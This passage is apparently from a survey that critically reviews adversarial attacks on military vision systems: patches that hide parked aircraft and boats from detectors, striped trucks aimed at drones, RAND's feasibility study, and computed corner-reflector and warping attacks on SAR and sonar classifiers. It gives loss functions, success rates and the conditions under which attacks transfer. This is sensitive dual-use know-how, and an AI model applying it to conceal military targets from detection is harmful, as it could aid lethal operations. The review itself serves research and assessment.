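In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues applied this method to parked aircraft. The team came from TNO, the Dutch Ministry of Defence and three universities. They wanted an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to spread over a large aircraft and may leave its outline recognisable. They assumed a system in which software searches drone images and passes only its detections to a person, who would therefore never see an aircraft that the software missed.

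Their loss function had three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\mathrm{nps}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{tv}} + L_{\mathrm{obj}} .$$

$L_{\mathrm{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score anywhere in the image, so reducing it removes detections. $L_{\mathrm{nps}}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. $L_{\mathrm{tv}}$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the patch from turning into fine noise. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two penalties. Aircraft in overhead images can point in any direction, so the researchers rotated the patch by random angles over the full circle, and the finished patches consisted mostly of rings.

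The experiments used a public collection of satellite and Google Earth images, with 2,200 image tiles for computing the patches and 850 others for testing them. The target was YOLOv2, with published weights trained on this collection. The experiments also included a patch of random coloured noise for each arrangement, because any cover makes an aircraft harder to recognise. The table gives average precision (AP), which is the same as mAP for a single class of object. The percentages refer to the width and height of the box around the aircraft.

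| Patch | AP with noise patch | AP with computed patch |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, on the aircraft | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 10%, on the aircraft | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 20%, beside the aircraft | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The large computed patch hid almost everything from the detector, but a noise patch of the same size halved AP. The small patch, which covered 1% of the box, is better evidence for the method because noise made little difference at that size and the computed patch reduced AP by 0.56 more. A patch on the ground beside the aircraft would be easier to deploy, but it was much weaker. Making the small patch less colourful removed most of its effect, and two smaller patches were no better than one.

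When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the small size, it reduced AP by only 0.24 more than noise did, less than half the effect of the patch computed for that size. They counted the detector's own detections on the unaltered images as the right answers, so AP started at 1.00 and the results cover only aircraft that the detector could already find.

For an airliner with a length and wingspan of 35 metres, the large patch would be 7 metres wide and the small one 3.5 metres. The fuselage is only about 4 metres wide. Wise and Plested object that such patches can extend past the edges of the aircraft and so could not be attached to it. This objection applies more to the large patch than to the small one.

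Adhikari and colleagues did not print any patches, but they expected printed ones to have a similar effect because printed patterns had already hidden people from detectors. Those people were close to the camera, however, and the patterns covered much of their bodies.

### Blending the patch into the aircraft

People would easily notice bright rings on a grey aircraft. Wise and Plested, at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, tried to make the patch less conspicuous. They measured visibility with a perceptual colour distance formula, which estimates how different two colours look to a person, and compared the patch with the part of the aircraft it covered. Their software alternated between making the patch more deceptive and bringing its colours closer to the aircraft's. It also rotated, cropped and brightened or darkened the images. In an early test, these changes lowered the detector's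 mAP to 0.13, compared with 0.44 without them.

The final patch reduced mAP from 1.00 to 0.07. A patch computed with an established method that ignored visibility also reduced it to 0.07, but had a colour distance of 4,347, compared with 2,855 for the final patch. Plain white and black squares reduced mAP only to about 0.69, so most of the drop came from the computed colours.

In a second set of runs, the patches that blended in better were worse at concealing the aircraft. With a deceptive update in every iteration, mAP fell to 0.11 and the colour distance was 2,635. With one in every second iteration, mAP was 0.36 and the distance was 1,809. With one in every fourth, the distance dropped to 854 but mAP was 0.68, so the patch that blended in best concealed the aircraft no better than a white square would have.

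These results come from five photographs of aircraft. Wise and Plested computed a separate patch for each photograph, tested it on that photograph, and used the same five to choose the settings. An aircraft cannot change its pattern for every picture, so an operational patch would have to pass a much harder test. The word "imperceptible" in the title is also too strong. The new patch reduced the calculated colour distance by about a third compared with the older one, but the study did not ask people whether they could see it.

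### Hulls of uncrewed boats

Ukrainian forces have struck warships with uncrewed boats, and the Houthis in Yemen have used them against merchant ships. A port can use shore cameras to pick out such boats among ordinary traffic. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested whether a patch on the hull could hide the boat from the camera's detector or make the detector classify it as a harmless one.

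The patch was a smooth square in printable colours on the lower hull. It was usually about 35% as wide as the shorter side of the box around the boat. That side was 32 pixels for the smallest boats in the test, which made the patch only about 11 pixels wide. Each optimisation step averaged the loss over four random draws of viewing conditions, patch size and position. The seven viewing conditions were scale, rotation, motion blur, glare, spray, a low camera angle and a rough sea. The test later applied the same simulated effects at five levels of severity.

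At some of the higher levels, the simulated conditions could hide a boat that had no patch, so Reifschneider excluded every image in which this happened. The table gives the share of the remaining boats that the patch hid in the basic view.

| Attacker's access | Target | Boats hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Small and large YOLO11 | 18% and 23% |
| A related model of another size | Small and large YOLO11 | 18–29% |
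| A model of a different design | RT-DETR | 5–8% |

Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images. The 18% in the first row is 6 boats out of 33, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 34%. The 29% exceeds the attacker's best result with full knowledge by only two or three boats. The drop against RT-DETR, a detector that uses a transformer network, does stand out, because the patch hid just two or three boats. Glare and spray raised the miss rates by as much as 22 percentage points, and the worst case against RT-DETR was 16.7%. Reifschneider reports no test with a plain square of the same size, so some of these misses may come simply from covering part of the hull.

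None of the patches made a hostile boat look harmless. This is weaker evidence than 420 independent failures would be, because the 420 attempts reused the same few dozen images with different models and target classes. If 420 independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate would very probably be below 1%. With about 35 independent images, it could still be as high as 8%. The tests also used only one method of making patches, and the detector had learned the hostile class from just 261 images. Shapira and colleagues had earlier reported getting cars labelled as buses in more than 90% of trials, on screen and with printed patches, so relabelling is possible for some objects. Reifschneider suggests that smaller targets, scarcer training data or different detectors may explain the difference.

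The hull and aircraft patches were all digital. A boat's owner also has an easier way to get the boat labelled harmless. The Houthis have used real fishing boats and put dummies aboard, and neither requires knowledge of the camera's software.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks with bold white stripes over their dark green paint. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one like a zebra's coat and one of swirling leaf shapes, both of which extend to the wheels. Ukraine was then using drones to hunt supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, these included the American-made Hornet, on which software may flag a target, an operator selects it, and the drone flies into it without further steering. A Russian military blogger quoted in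 Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) called the paint an attempt to confuse the drones' guidance.

Camouflage meant for machines has apparently reached a battlefield, as stripes painted on trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images in the training data. Achieving this requires no gradients, substitute model or knowledge of the drone. By the definition used in this field, the stripes are a disguise rather than an adversarial pattern, unless somebody selected them by testing them against a model.

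Photographs cannot show whether the stripes came from a computed pattern, since one simplified for a paintbrush might also end up as stripes. The designs differ, and the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony*, describes the painting as rather amateurish, which suggests improvisation. An experiment could compare the stripes with others of the same contrast and coverage. If they all worked equally well, the effect would come from unfamiliarity. If one arrangement worked much better, the network's own weaknesses would be involved.

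Unfamiliar paint could still be effective. In the aircraft studies, a large patch of random noise halved the detector's score and a plain white square cut it by almost a third, although each covered only part of the aircraft. The stripes cover a whole truck and are broad enough to remain visible from far away. Russia did something comparable in 2023 when it laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft under tyres, though she gave no figures.

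The paint's effect may also depend on whether the drone's software is searching for a target or tracking one. Newdick thinks the paint is meant to stop drones from finding trucks during the search. Once an operator has selected a truck, some drones home in by matching each new view with an earlier one, and strong contrast might help them do this. One Russian military channel quoted by iDNES.cz doubts that stripes would confuse this kind of tracking, and another mocks the idea. Thermal cameras may not detect the paint, especially at longer wavelengths.

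It is unknown whether the stripes have saved any trucks. The published accounts give no detection rates for striped and plain trucks, no comparison of losses and no details of the Ukrainian models. Loss figures alone would be hard to interpret, because striped trucks may use different roads or carry better jamming equipment. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting but declined to give specifics.

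Any benefit will probably be short-lived. Humphreys expects that a model would need retraining on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern. The Economist, in an article republished in Spanish by Infobae in July 2026, adds that striped trucks will enter the training data once they are common. Newdick points out that drones could then learn to look for a pattern that nothing else on the battlefield has, which may leave striped trucks worse off than plain ones. Human pilots, who still fly most combat drones, will also spot the stripes easily.

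### From laboratory result to military threat

For an adversarial pattern to protect an object in a real conflict, four premises must all hold:

1. The attacker knows enough about the model to compute a pattern that works against it.
2. He can get the pattern into the model's input.
3. The pattern still works under real conditions.
4. No other check reveals the object.

With digital access, the hard part is breaking into the system. With physical access, it is making the pattern survive.

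The most detailed sceptical study is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, from RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US armed forces. It considers a scenario in which one side searches for a valuable object with software that analyses camera images, radar images and intercepted signals, while the other side tries to hide it. The study concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, but it does not examine attacks that create false targets.

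Zhang and colleagues at RAND largely set aside digital attacks, arguing that anyone who can change sensor data must already be inside the defender's network and could do something more destructive. This is a good reason to protect the network first, but it doesn't show that the attacker would choose destruction. An attack that makes a detector miss vehicles may go unnoticed for weeks, and Zhang and colleagues themselves note that an intruder could alter data subtly while keeping access. The insiders and compromised suppliers whom van Lier and colleagues mention would have the same choice. RAND's conclusion therefore covers only physical attacks.

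### What the attacker has to know

RAND cites the amount of knowledge an attacker needs as one reason for doubt, but its own experiment provides little support for this. The researchers trained a small classifier on 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and it identified 73% of them correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, using a substitute model when the attacker lacked the original.

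| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Network design and training data | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attack was only 10 percentage points less effective when the attacker had no prior knowledge. Accuracy rose no higher than 20% even when the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera.

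Other experiments suggest that this understates how much an attack weakens when the attacker doesn't know the detector. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their substitute model closely resembled the target because their photographs were so uniform. In tests by Manasut and colleagues, attacks made on one ship detector lost nearly all their effect on another when the two shared no training images. Hull patches hid only 5–8% of boats when the attacker had to guess the detector's design. A military detector trained on secret images would probably resemble the last two cases more than RAND's.

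But the attacker may not need to guess, because one-way drones carry their models into enemy territory, and an opponent who recovers an intact drone could try to extract the weights. RAND considers having the defender train several models on separate parts of the data and switch to a fresh one when a model is stolen. However, each of three models trained on a third of the data kept only 10–12% accuracy under an attacker who knew nothing about the model, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

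Public models also help attackers. Adhikari and colleagues had full knowledge of the aircraft detector they attacked because its weights were online. A defender who retrains a public detector on secret images can keep the final weights private, but an opponent may still guess the model family. Hull patches computed on a related YOLO model worked about as well as those computed on the target itself, but the two models shared their training images, so the result doesn't show how much a secret collection would protect. Fu and colleagues' attacks through public image encoders show that a secret vision-language model can be vulnerable if it has familiar parts.

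### A printed patch in the desert

RAND's main evidence against physical attacks is a field test in which a drone, flying at heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres), filmed a Jeep driving through high desert and dense foliage. The researchers put printed patches on the Jeep in some runs and on the ground along its route in others. They had computed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors and designed one patch to work at different sizes.

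The patches reduced detection to nearly zero on all three detectors when pasted digitally into images, but the printed ones were much less effective. With the drone at about 100 feet, two detectors drew separate boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one box around the whole vehicle, which would hardly conceal it. At greater heights, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working, although the detectors could still find the Jeep.

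This test is stronger evidence than any digital study against the premise that patterns survive real conditions, but it changed several things at once. The digital patches were tested in images that had been used to train the detectors, while the printed ones were tested in new video of a desert, which two of the detectors had not been designed for. None of the three detectors had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building. The report gives no detection rates for the printed patches. It shows that patches that work digitally can fail outdoors, but not how much of the loss came from printing, distance or unfamiliar scenery.

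RAND also estimates that hiding from a surveillance aircraft 250 kilometres away might take a patch the size of a football field. That follows if the patch shrinks in the image as the distance grows, but the resolution on the target matters more than the distance. A camera that can recognise a vehicle at that range needs a lens long enough to put a useful number of pixels on it, and a patch covering a fixed part of the vehicle gets a fixed share of those pixels. RAND's objection is strongest where the camera resolves just enough of a vehicle to detect it but too little of the pattern for the patch to work, as happened above 100 feet.

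Video gives the defender many chances. RAND calculates that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds:

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 30\ \text{per second}} \approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}.$$

A note in the report adds the condition that errors in different frames are unrelated. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Failures may therefore come in clusters. A drone on a steady course might miss the vehicle for much longer than 3.3 seconds, then detect it steadily for several seconds when the drone turns.

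Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce other published attacks. They succeeded with many but not all, and suspect that some of the published examples were cherry-picked.

### What else could reveal the object

A patch that defeats one detector at one size may fail at another, so RAND recommends running detectors on the same image at several scales. It also recommends combining sensors, because radar and radio receivers don't detect printed colours. Reifschneider likewise notes that if a patch hides a boat from the camera, the boat's radar track has no matching camera detection, and a simple comparison can raise an alarm. A boat that passes as a fishing vessel avoids this alarm, so Reifschneider then compared each boat's apparent type with its movement.

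More sensors do not guarantee a better decision. RAND examines a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. A cheap attack drone may not even have a second type of sensor.

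Human review is less effective against attacks that hide objects than against those that cause false alarms. In RAND's scenario, people check what the software has detected but see only a small part of everything else, so they can reject a false alarm but are unlikely to see a missed vehicle. RAND acknowledges this problem and proposes spot checks by people who watch for patterns of failure. Once these reviewers find an attack, developers can train the model on examples of it. RAND estimates that software updates take hours, while developing countermeasures takes days or weeks. Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a single graphics card to compute each patch, so an attacker who knew the updated model could compute a new pattern fairly quickly, although repainting a fleet would take longer.

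Even if all four premises hold, an attacker might prefer a simpler method. RAND compared an adversarial perturbation with simpler distortions on recordings of Mandarin speech. Software that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on the original recordings, 70% with the perturbation, 56% with added static and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison favours the simple methods because the researchers had computed the perturbation against software that transcribes speech, so it had to transfer to a different task. RAND ran no such comparison for vehicles. A computed pattern would be worth the trouble only if it hid a truck better than stripes, nets or old tyres, and none of these studies compared them on a real vehicle.

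## Perturbations in radar images

Printed colours do not show up on radar, so an attacker trying to mislead a radar classifier has to change either the finished image or the echoes the radar builds it from. Researchers have so far tried both only on computers, mostly with one set of images from the 1990s.

### From echoes to an image

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, describe how a typical synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works. An aircraft flies past the scene and sends out identical pulses, each a short sweep through a band of frequencies. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and the change in the echo from one pulse to the next gives the position along the flight path. Software focuses the recorded echoes into an image and keeps only the strength of the signal at each pixel. The finest detail in the two directions is roughly

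$$\Delta_{\text{range}} = \frac{c}{2B} \approx 0.25\ \text{m}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{along}} = \frac{\lambda}{4\sin(\phi/2)} \approx 0.31\ \text{m}.$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $B$ the width of the frequency sweep, $\lambda$ the wavelength and $\phi$ the angle through which the radar's viewpoint moves. The values follow from the settings in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which uses a 590 MHz sweep around 9.6 GHz and an angle of about three degrees. At a distance of 4,500 metres, the radar covers that angle by flying about 230 metres.

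A 30-centimetre pixel of grassland contains many blades, clods and stones, and each sends back its own wave. The wavelength is only about 3 centimetres, so small differences in distance decide whether these waves reinforce or cancel each other. If wave $k$ has strength $a_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, the pixel's brightness is

$$I = \Big|\sum_k a_k e^{i\varphi_k}\Big| .$$

Two neighbouring pixels of the same field can differ greatly in brightness. This graininess, called speckle, is not receiver noise, because a radar flown again along exactly the same path would record almost the same pattern if nothing on the ground had moved.

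In radar images, vehicles appear as clusters of bright points with a dark shadow behind them, where the radar waves do not reach. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) explains that a bridge can look like several parallel bridges because its echoes return by different paths. People find such images hard to read, so they depend more on software, and an attacker has less need to make perturbations subtle.

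A pixel attack on an 88-by-88-pixel image can set 7,744 values independently, but an object placed in the scene cannot. A small reflector adds a wave to the echoes, and the radar's processing focuses that wave into a spot with fainter side lobes, so neighbouring pixels change together. A reflector in a shadow receives hardly any radar energy, so it cannot brighten the shadow. The spot may also disappear when the radar images the scene from another side. Objects may therefore be unable to produce a pattern that raises one pixel slightly and lowers the next, although an intruder in the radar's computer could still apply it.

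### The MSTAR images

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public image set from a US military research programme. It shows ten types of ground vehicle, including two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer, each alone in the centre of its image. In the standard test, networks train on 2,747 images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and classify 2,425 taken from 15 degrees. Accuracy rose from 85% in 2014 to 99% in 2016.

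The test is easier than these scores suggest. In the standard split, each type is represented by a single vehicle, with the same serial number in the training and test images. Lemeire and colleagues add that all images of a type show the same physical scene, and *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the scenes as flat grassland. The test images of the T-72, for example, show the same tank on the same ground as the training images, from an angle two degrees lower.

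### Changing pixels and bending the image

Peng and colleagues tested pixel attacks on eight networks, using 1,000 images that all eight had classified correctly. They limited the perturbation to about 0.8/255, a tenth of the limit for TNO's universal pattern. Projected gradient descent fooled the networks on 42% of images on average, but the rate ranged from 2% for AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, to 100% for MobileNetV2. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut the average to 3%.

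A more robust pixel attack, which smoothed its changes over neighbouring pixels under an L2 limit, fooled the networks on 80% of images before filtering and 69% after.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps the image using nine control points in a three-by-three grid. Moving a point stretches the image around it. The attack repeatedly calculates how moving each point would change the loss, then adjusts the points. The central point, which lies over the vehicle, can move less than the eight outer points, so most of the warping happens in the background.

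When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the warp succeeded on an average of 78.6% of images across eight networks, ranging from 71% to 86%. Projected gradient descent reached 73.0%, and the best of the eight rival methods reached 74.1%. This comparison may understate pixel attacks. The C&W method, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the answer, succeeded on 69.6% of images here but on 99.8% in the tests by Peng and colleagues. The networks and settings differed, but C&W typically changed pixels by nine grey levels in the weaker result, which suggests that it was poorly tuned.

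The warp itself is not tiny. Its reported signal-to-noise ratio of 30.1 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of

$$255 \times 10^{-30.1/20} \approx 8\ \text{grey levels},$$

compared with about 7 for projected gradient descent. On a scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the warped images scored 0.57 and those from projected gradient descent 0.51. Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University call the warp imperceptible but report no test with viewers.

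Objects placed near a vehicle would not bend the image of the ground around it, so the attack needs digital access. The Fudan team says the attack remains difficult to carry out physically, but suggests that a jammer sending false echoes might be one way to do it.

### Adding reflectors to the scene

A corner reflector is made of three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. It needs no power, sends radar waves back towards their source over a wide range of directions, and appears as a bright point in the image. An attacker who can reach the vehicle but not the radar could use a few of them.

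Peng and colleagues described each reflecting object, or scatterer, by seven numbers, including its strength, position, length and orientation, and used gradients to adjust them. One simulated scatterer fooled the eight networks on 53.7% of images on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. But the team computed a new arrangement for every image, so an attacker in the field would have to know the radar's viewing position and rearrange the objects for each pass.

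Many of those scatterers also lay in the shadow. In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023), Ye, Kannan and colleagues discarded every scatterer that was not on the vehicle. The earlier method, using three scatterers, then succeeded on 40% to 88% of images, depending on which of nine networks it attacked. A new method that moved scatterers onto the vehicle during the search succeeded on 77% to 100%, although the test used only 100 images.

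Lemeire and colleagues removed the need to know the radar's direction. As with printed patches, they looked for one arrangement that works on average over many views:

$$\max_{\Theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(O_n + R_n(\Theta)),\,y\big).$$

$O_n$ is the original image from direction $n$, and $R_n(\Theta)$ is the simulated image of the reflectors from that direction. $\Theta$ lists the reflectors' positions and orientations, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct class and $L$ is the loss. In the main test, four 30-centimetre reflectors faced directions 90 degrees apart, so that one came into view as another went out of view. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful arrangements, searched for one arrangement per type of vehicle. The table shows results against AConvNet, a classifier the attacker had full knowledge of.

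| Reflectors | Knowledge of the radar's direction | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | None | 7.4% |
| 3, computed | None | 40.7% |
| 4, computed | None | 69.1% |
| 8, computed | None | 82.2% |
| 1, computed | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, computed | Exact | 99.2% |

The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% suggests that the reflectors' arrangement matters, not just the presence of bright points. However, the random reflectors had random tilts and could lie anywhere in the scene, so some were probably dim or far from the vehicle. A fairer control would have placed the reflectors randomly near the vehicle but kept the computed tilts. The 99.2% figure is also optimistic, because each arrangement was tested only on the image used to compute it.

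Arrangements computed on AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, on 76.9% of images, so an attacker does not always need full knowledge of the target network. Arrangements computed on other networks transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool.

Defences against pixel changes may not work against reflectors. When Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet on pixel perturbations, its accuracy against three scatterers rose only from 8% to 11%. Training on scatterers raised that accuracy to 46% but reduced accuracy under a pixel attack from 42% to 13%.

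Nobody has measured any of these attacks with a real radar, and Lemeire and colleagues report that no published study has tested a physical attack on SAR in flight. Their model of a single reflector agrees well with measurements, but their simulation ignores waves that bounce between the reflector and the hull. It also ignores that parts of the vehicle can block a reflector from view. Because MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, they also had to assume a reflector's strength. They chose half that of the brightest point on a typical vehicle.

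Peng and colleagues simplified the physics further by adding the scatterer's brightness to that of the original image. Two real echoes of strength 1 can combine to a strength anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on their phases, but this simulation always gives 2.

### Do classifiers rely on the background?

Zhang and colleagues at Fudan argue that SAR classifiers are weak partly because they rely on the ground around the vehicle. By their account, a network can look robust because changes to the vehicle hardly affect it, then fail when the background changes, so their warp bends the background most.

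There is good evidence that networks use the background. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Li and colleagues divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, and measured how much each region added to the score for the correct class, averaged over every order in which the regions could be added. The ground's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. This is a rough measure. The ground's share was 34% in one of those networks, but *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports 56% for the same design under different conditions.

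It is much less clear that this reliance on the background makes the networks easier to attack. Peng and colleagues' search succeeded on 20.9% of images when it started with a scatterer in the background, and on 45.6% when it started with one on the vehicle or its shadow. This is evidence against the background being the main weak point, but one bright spot is a poor test of a network that responds to the texture of a whole field. The Fudan warp generally became more effective when the researchers loosened either limit, including the one on the vehicle.

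Researchers also disagree about whether SAR classifiers are unusually fragile. Lemeire and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which digital attacks worked better on SAR images than on photographs, whereas the Fudan team argues that SAR attacks often need more visible changes. Attacks can also reduce the accuracy of ordinary photograph classifiers to 0%, even without the matching backgrounds found in MSTAR.

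The rival explanation is that networks can score well on the dataset by relying on the background. If each vehicle stands on its own patch of ground in both training and test images, the ground helps identify the vehicle. Shaya notes that researchers warned of this in 2004 and 2005, after several older recognition methods had scored highly by exploiting the shared ground. Li and colleagues found that the contrast between vehicle and ground differed by vehicle type in much the same way in training and test images. When they randomised this contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, although large networks still used its texture.

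A network can score well without using the background. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a different kind of model that reached 99.05% accuracy on MSTAR while mostly ignoring the background. When the researchers added misleading noise to the background of the training images, the same kind of model learned to use the noise, and its accuracy on clean images fell to 82%.

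Shaya also ran tests on a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. A network trained on two of the scenes classified vehicles in the other three, where random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| What the network sees | Accuracy in training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground without the vehicle | 75.6% | 6.9% |
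| Vehicle and nearby ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, removing the distant ground raised the network's accuracy by 8 percentage points, but most of the drop in accuracy remained. The background may still cause some of it, because the square around the vehicle was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box only 45, so about two-thirds of the square was ground. Training first on many other SAR images did not help, and a network trained this way relied slightly more on the background.

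The dataset explains the reliance on background better than anything peculiar to radar does, although Li and colleagues show that the choice of network also matters. Researchers could test whether this reliance makes attacks easier by training one network on the original images and another on the same vehicles with their backgrounds shuffled. They could then compare the smallest perturbations that fool each network, which none of these studies did.

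### From MSTAR to an operational radar

An attack's success rate on MSTAR is the share of correctly classified vehicle images that the attack causes the classifier to assign to any of the other nine classes. Mistaking one model of tank for another counts as much as mistaking a tank for a truck, though a commander might treat both tanks alike.

The test also skips the early steps of target recognition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that first search a large scene for possible targets, then discard false alarms, and finally classify what remains. Reflectors that confuse the classifier add bright points to the scene, which could make the vehicle easier to find during the search. Even if the system reports the wrong type of vehicle, the operator still knows that something is there.

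An operational classifier may also make many mistakes without an attacker. In Shaya's tests on ATRNet-STAR, accuracy fell to an average of 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and to 23% in new scenes. Attack success rates on MSTAR exclude images that the classifier already gets wrong, so they do not measure how much an attack would add to such errors. The same reflectors might work better or worse against a classifier trained on more varied ground and angles.

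An attacker would need to know the radar's settings, have a good substitute for its classifier, and mount the reflectors accurately without blocking hatches or sights. Printed patches lost much of their effect outdoors, and reflectors have not yet been tested in the same way. A test could compare airborne radar images of the same vehicle with computed reflectors, with randomly placed ones, and with none, on ground absent from the training images. Until such a test is done, the 69% figure applies only to AConvNet in simulation and cannot be used as the probability that a real vehicle would be misidentified.

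## Perturbations in sonar and underwater camera images

A side-scan sonar image looks much like a radar image, with bright echoes, dark shadows and speckle. Attacks on the two have reached about the same stage. Researchers have fooled classifiers by altering stored sonar images, but no published study seems to have put a computed pattern on the seabed and imaged it with sonar.

### How echoes become an image

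Each pulse of a side-scan sonar produces one line of the image. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so an echo from 75 metres away returns after a tenth of a second. An echo's arrival time determines its position across the image, and its strength determines the brightness there. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second and sending ten pulses a second adds a new line every 15 centimetres.

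If the sonar is 10 metres above the bottom, no part of the seabed is closer than 10 metres, so each line starts with a dark stretch that shows only water. The dark stretches on the left and right form the nadir gap.

Lei, Rajani and colleagues (2025), in *PhysDNet*, describe the brightness of the seabed with a model that treats it as a matt surface:

$$I = \rho \cdot \cos\theta \cdot L .$$

In this Lambertian model, $\rho$ is the reflectivity of the seabed, $\theta$ is the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the surface, and $L$ accounts for the energy lost on the way. A surface that faces the sonar has a small $\theta$ and appears bright, which is why the near side of a rock or a mine shows up as a highlight.

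Behind the highlight lies an acoustic shadow, where the object blocks the sound. On a flat bottom, an object of height $h$ at a horizontal distance $d$ from a sonar at altitude $H$ casts a shadow of length

$$s = \frac{h\,d}{H-h} .$$

An object one metre tall and 50 metres away casts a 5.6-metre shadow when the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, and a 12.5-metre shadow when it is 5 metres above. The shadow often shows an object's shape better than the highlight does, but it changes with every pass.

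Some black areas in sonar images are unrelated to the seabed. Aubard and colleagues show an image from a vehicle running at the surface in windy weather. Its sonar kept coming out of the water, which left black lines across the image, and the detector missed a wall.

### What could change in the water

An attacker with digital access can change any pixel, including one in the middle of a shadow. An attacker working on the seabed can alter its material or relief, and the sonar's geometry determines the effect on the image. Raising an object brightens its near side and lengthens its shadow. Covering it with sound-absorbing material may dim the highlight but leaves the shadow. Schabacker (2024), in a student project at the US Naval Academy, took side-scan images of an aluminium pyramid bare, under metal mesh and under foam, and the foam-covered pyramid still cast a shadow. Neither covering came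 from an attack on a neural network.

Under the reflection model, very slight changes in relief could be enough. On a flat seabed 50 metres from a sonar at an altitude of 10 metres, the sound arrives at a shallow angle, with $\cos\theta$ about 0.196. Tilting a patch of seabed one degree towards the sonar raises this to 0.213, which makes the patch 9% brighter. If brightness is proportional to echo strength, a pixel with a grey value of 100 rises by 9 levels, slightly more than the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

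But the sonar that Lei and colleagues used has pixels about 9 centimetres wide, and a one-degree tilt across that width raises one edge above the other by only 1.5 millimetres. That is half the wavelength of the sonar's 500 kHz sound, and at that scale echoes from neighbouring grains interfere and the simple model no longer holds. Currents would also move the sand, and a vehicle on a slightly different track would image it from other angles. A physical attacker would probably have to use larger shapes and compute them over many simulated passes, as Lemeire and colleagues did with radar reflectors.

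An attacker could also add sound. The sonar records any sound in its frequency band as if it were an echo, so an outside source brightens whatever part of the image line the sonar is recording at that moment, even a shadow. A long noise makes a streak. To change one chosen pixel, the attacker would have to know when the sonar sends its pulses and time the sound to about a tenth of a millisecond. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) lists perturbations that obey the physics of underwater sound among the open research problems.

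### The Lambertian attack

*Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (Ma et al., 2023) introduces the Lambertian Adversarial Sonar Attack (LASA), a step in this direction. LASA uses the reflection model to split a sonar image into three factors, presumably the reflectivity, angle and loss in the formula above. It then adjusts the factors and rebuilds the image.

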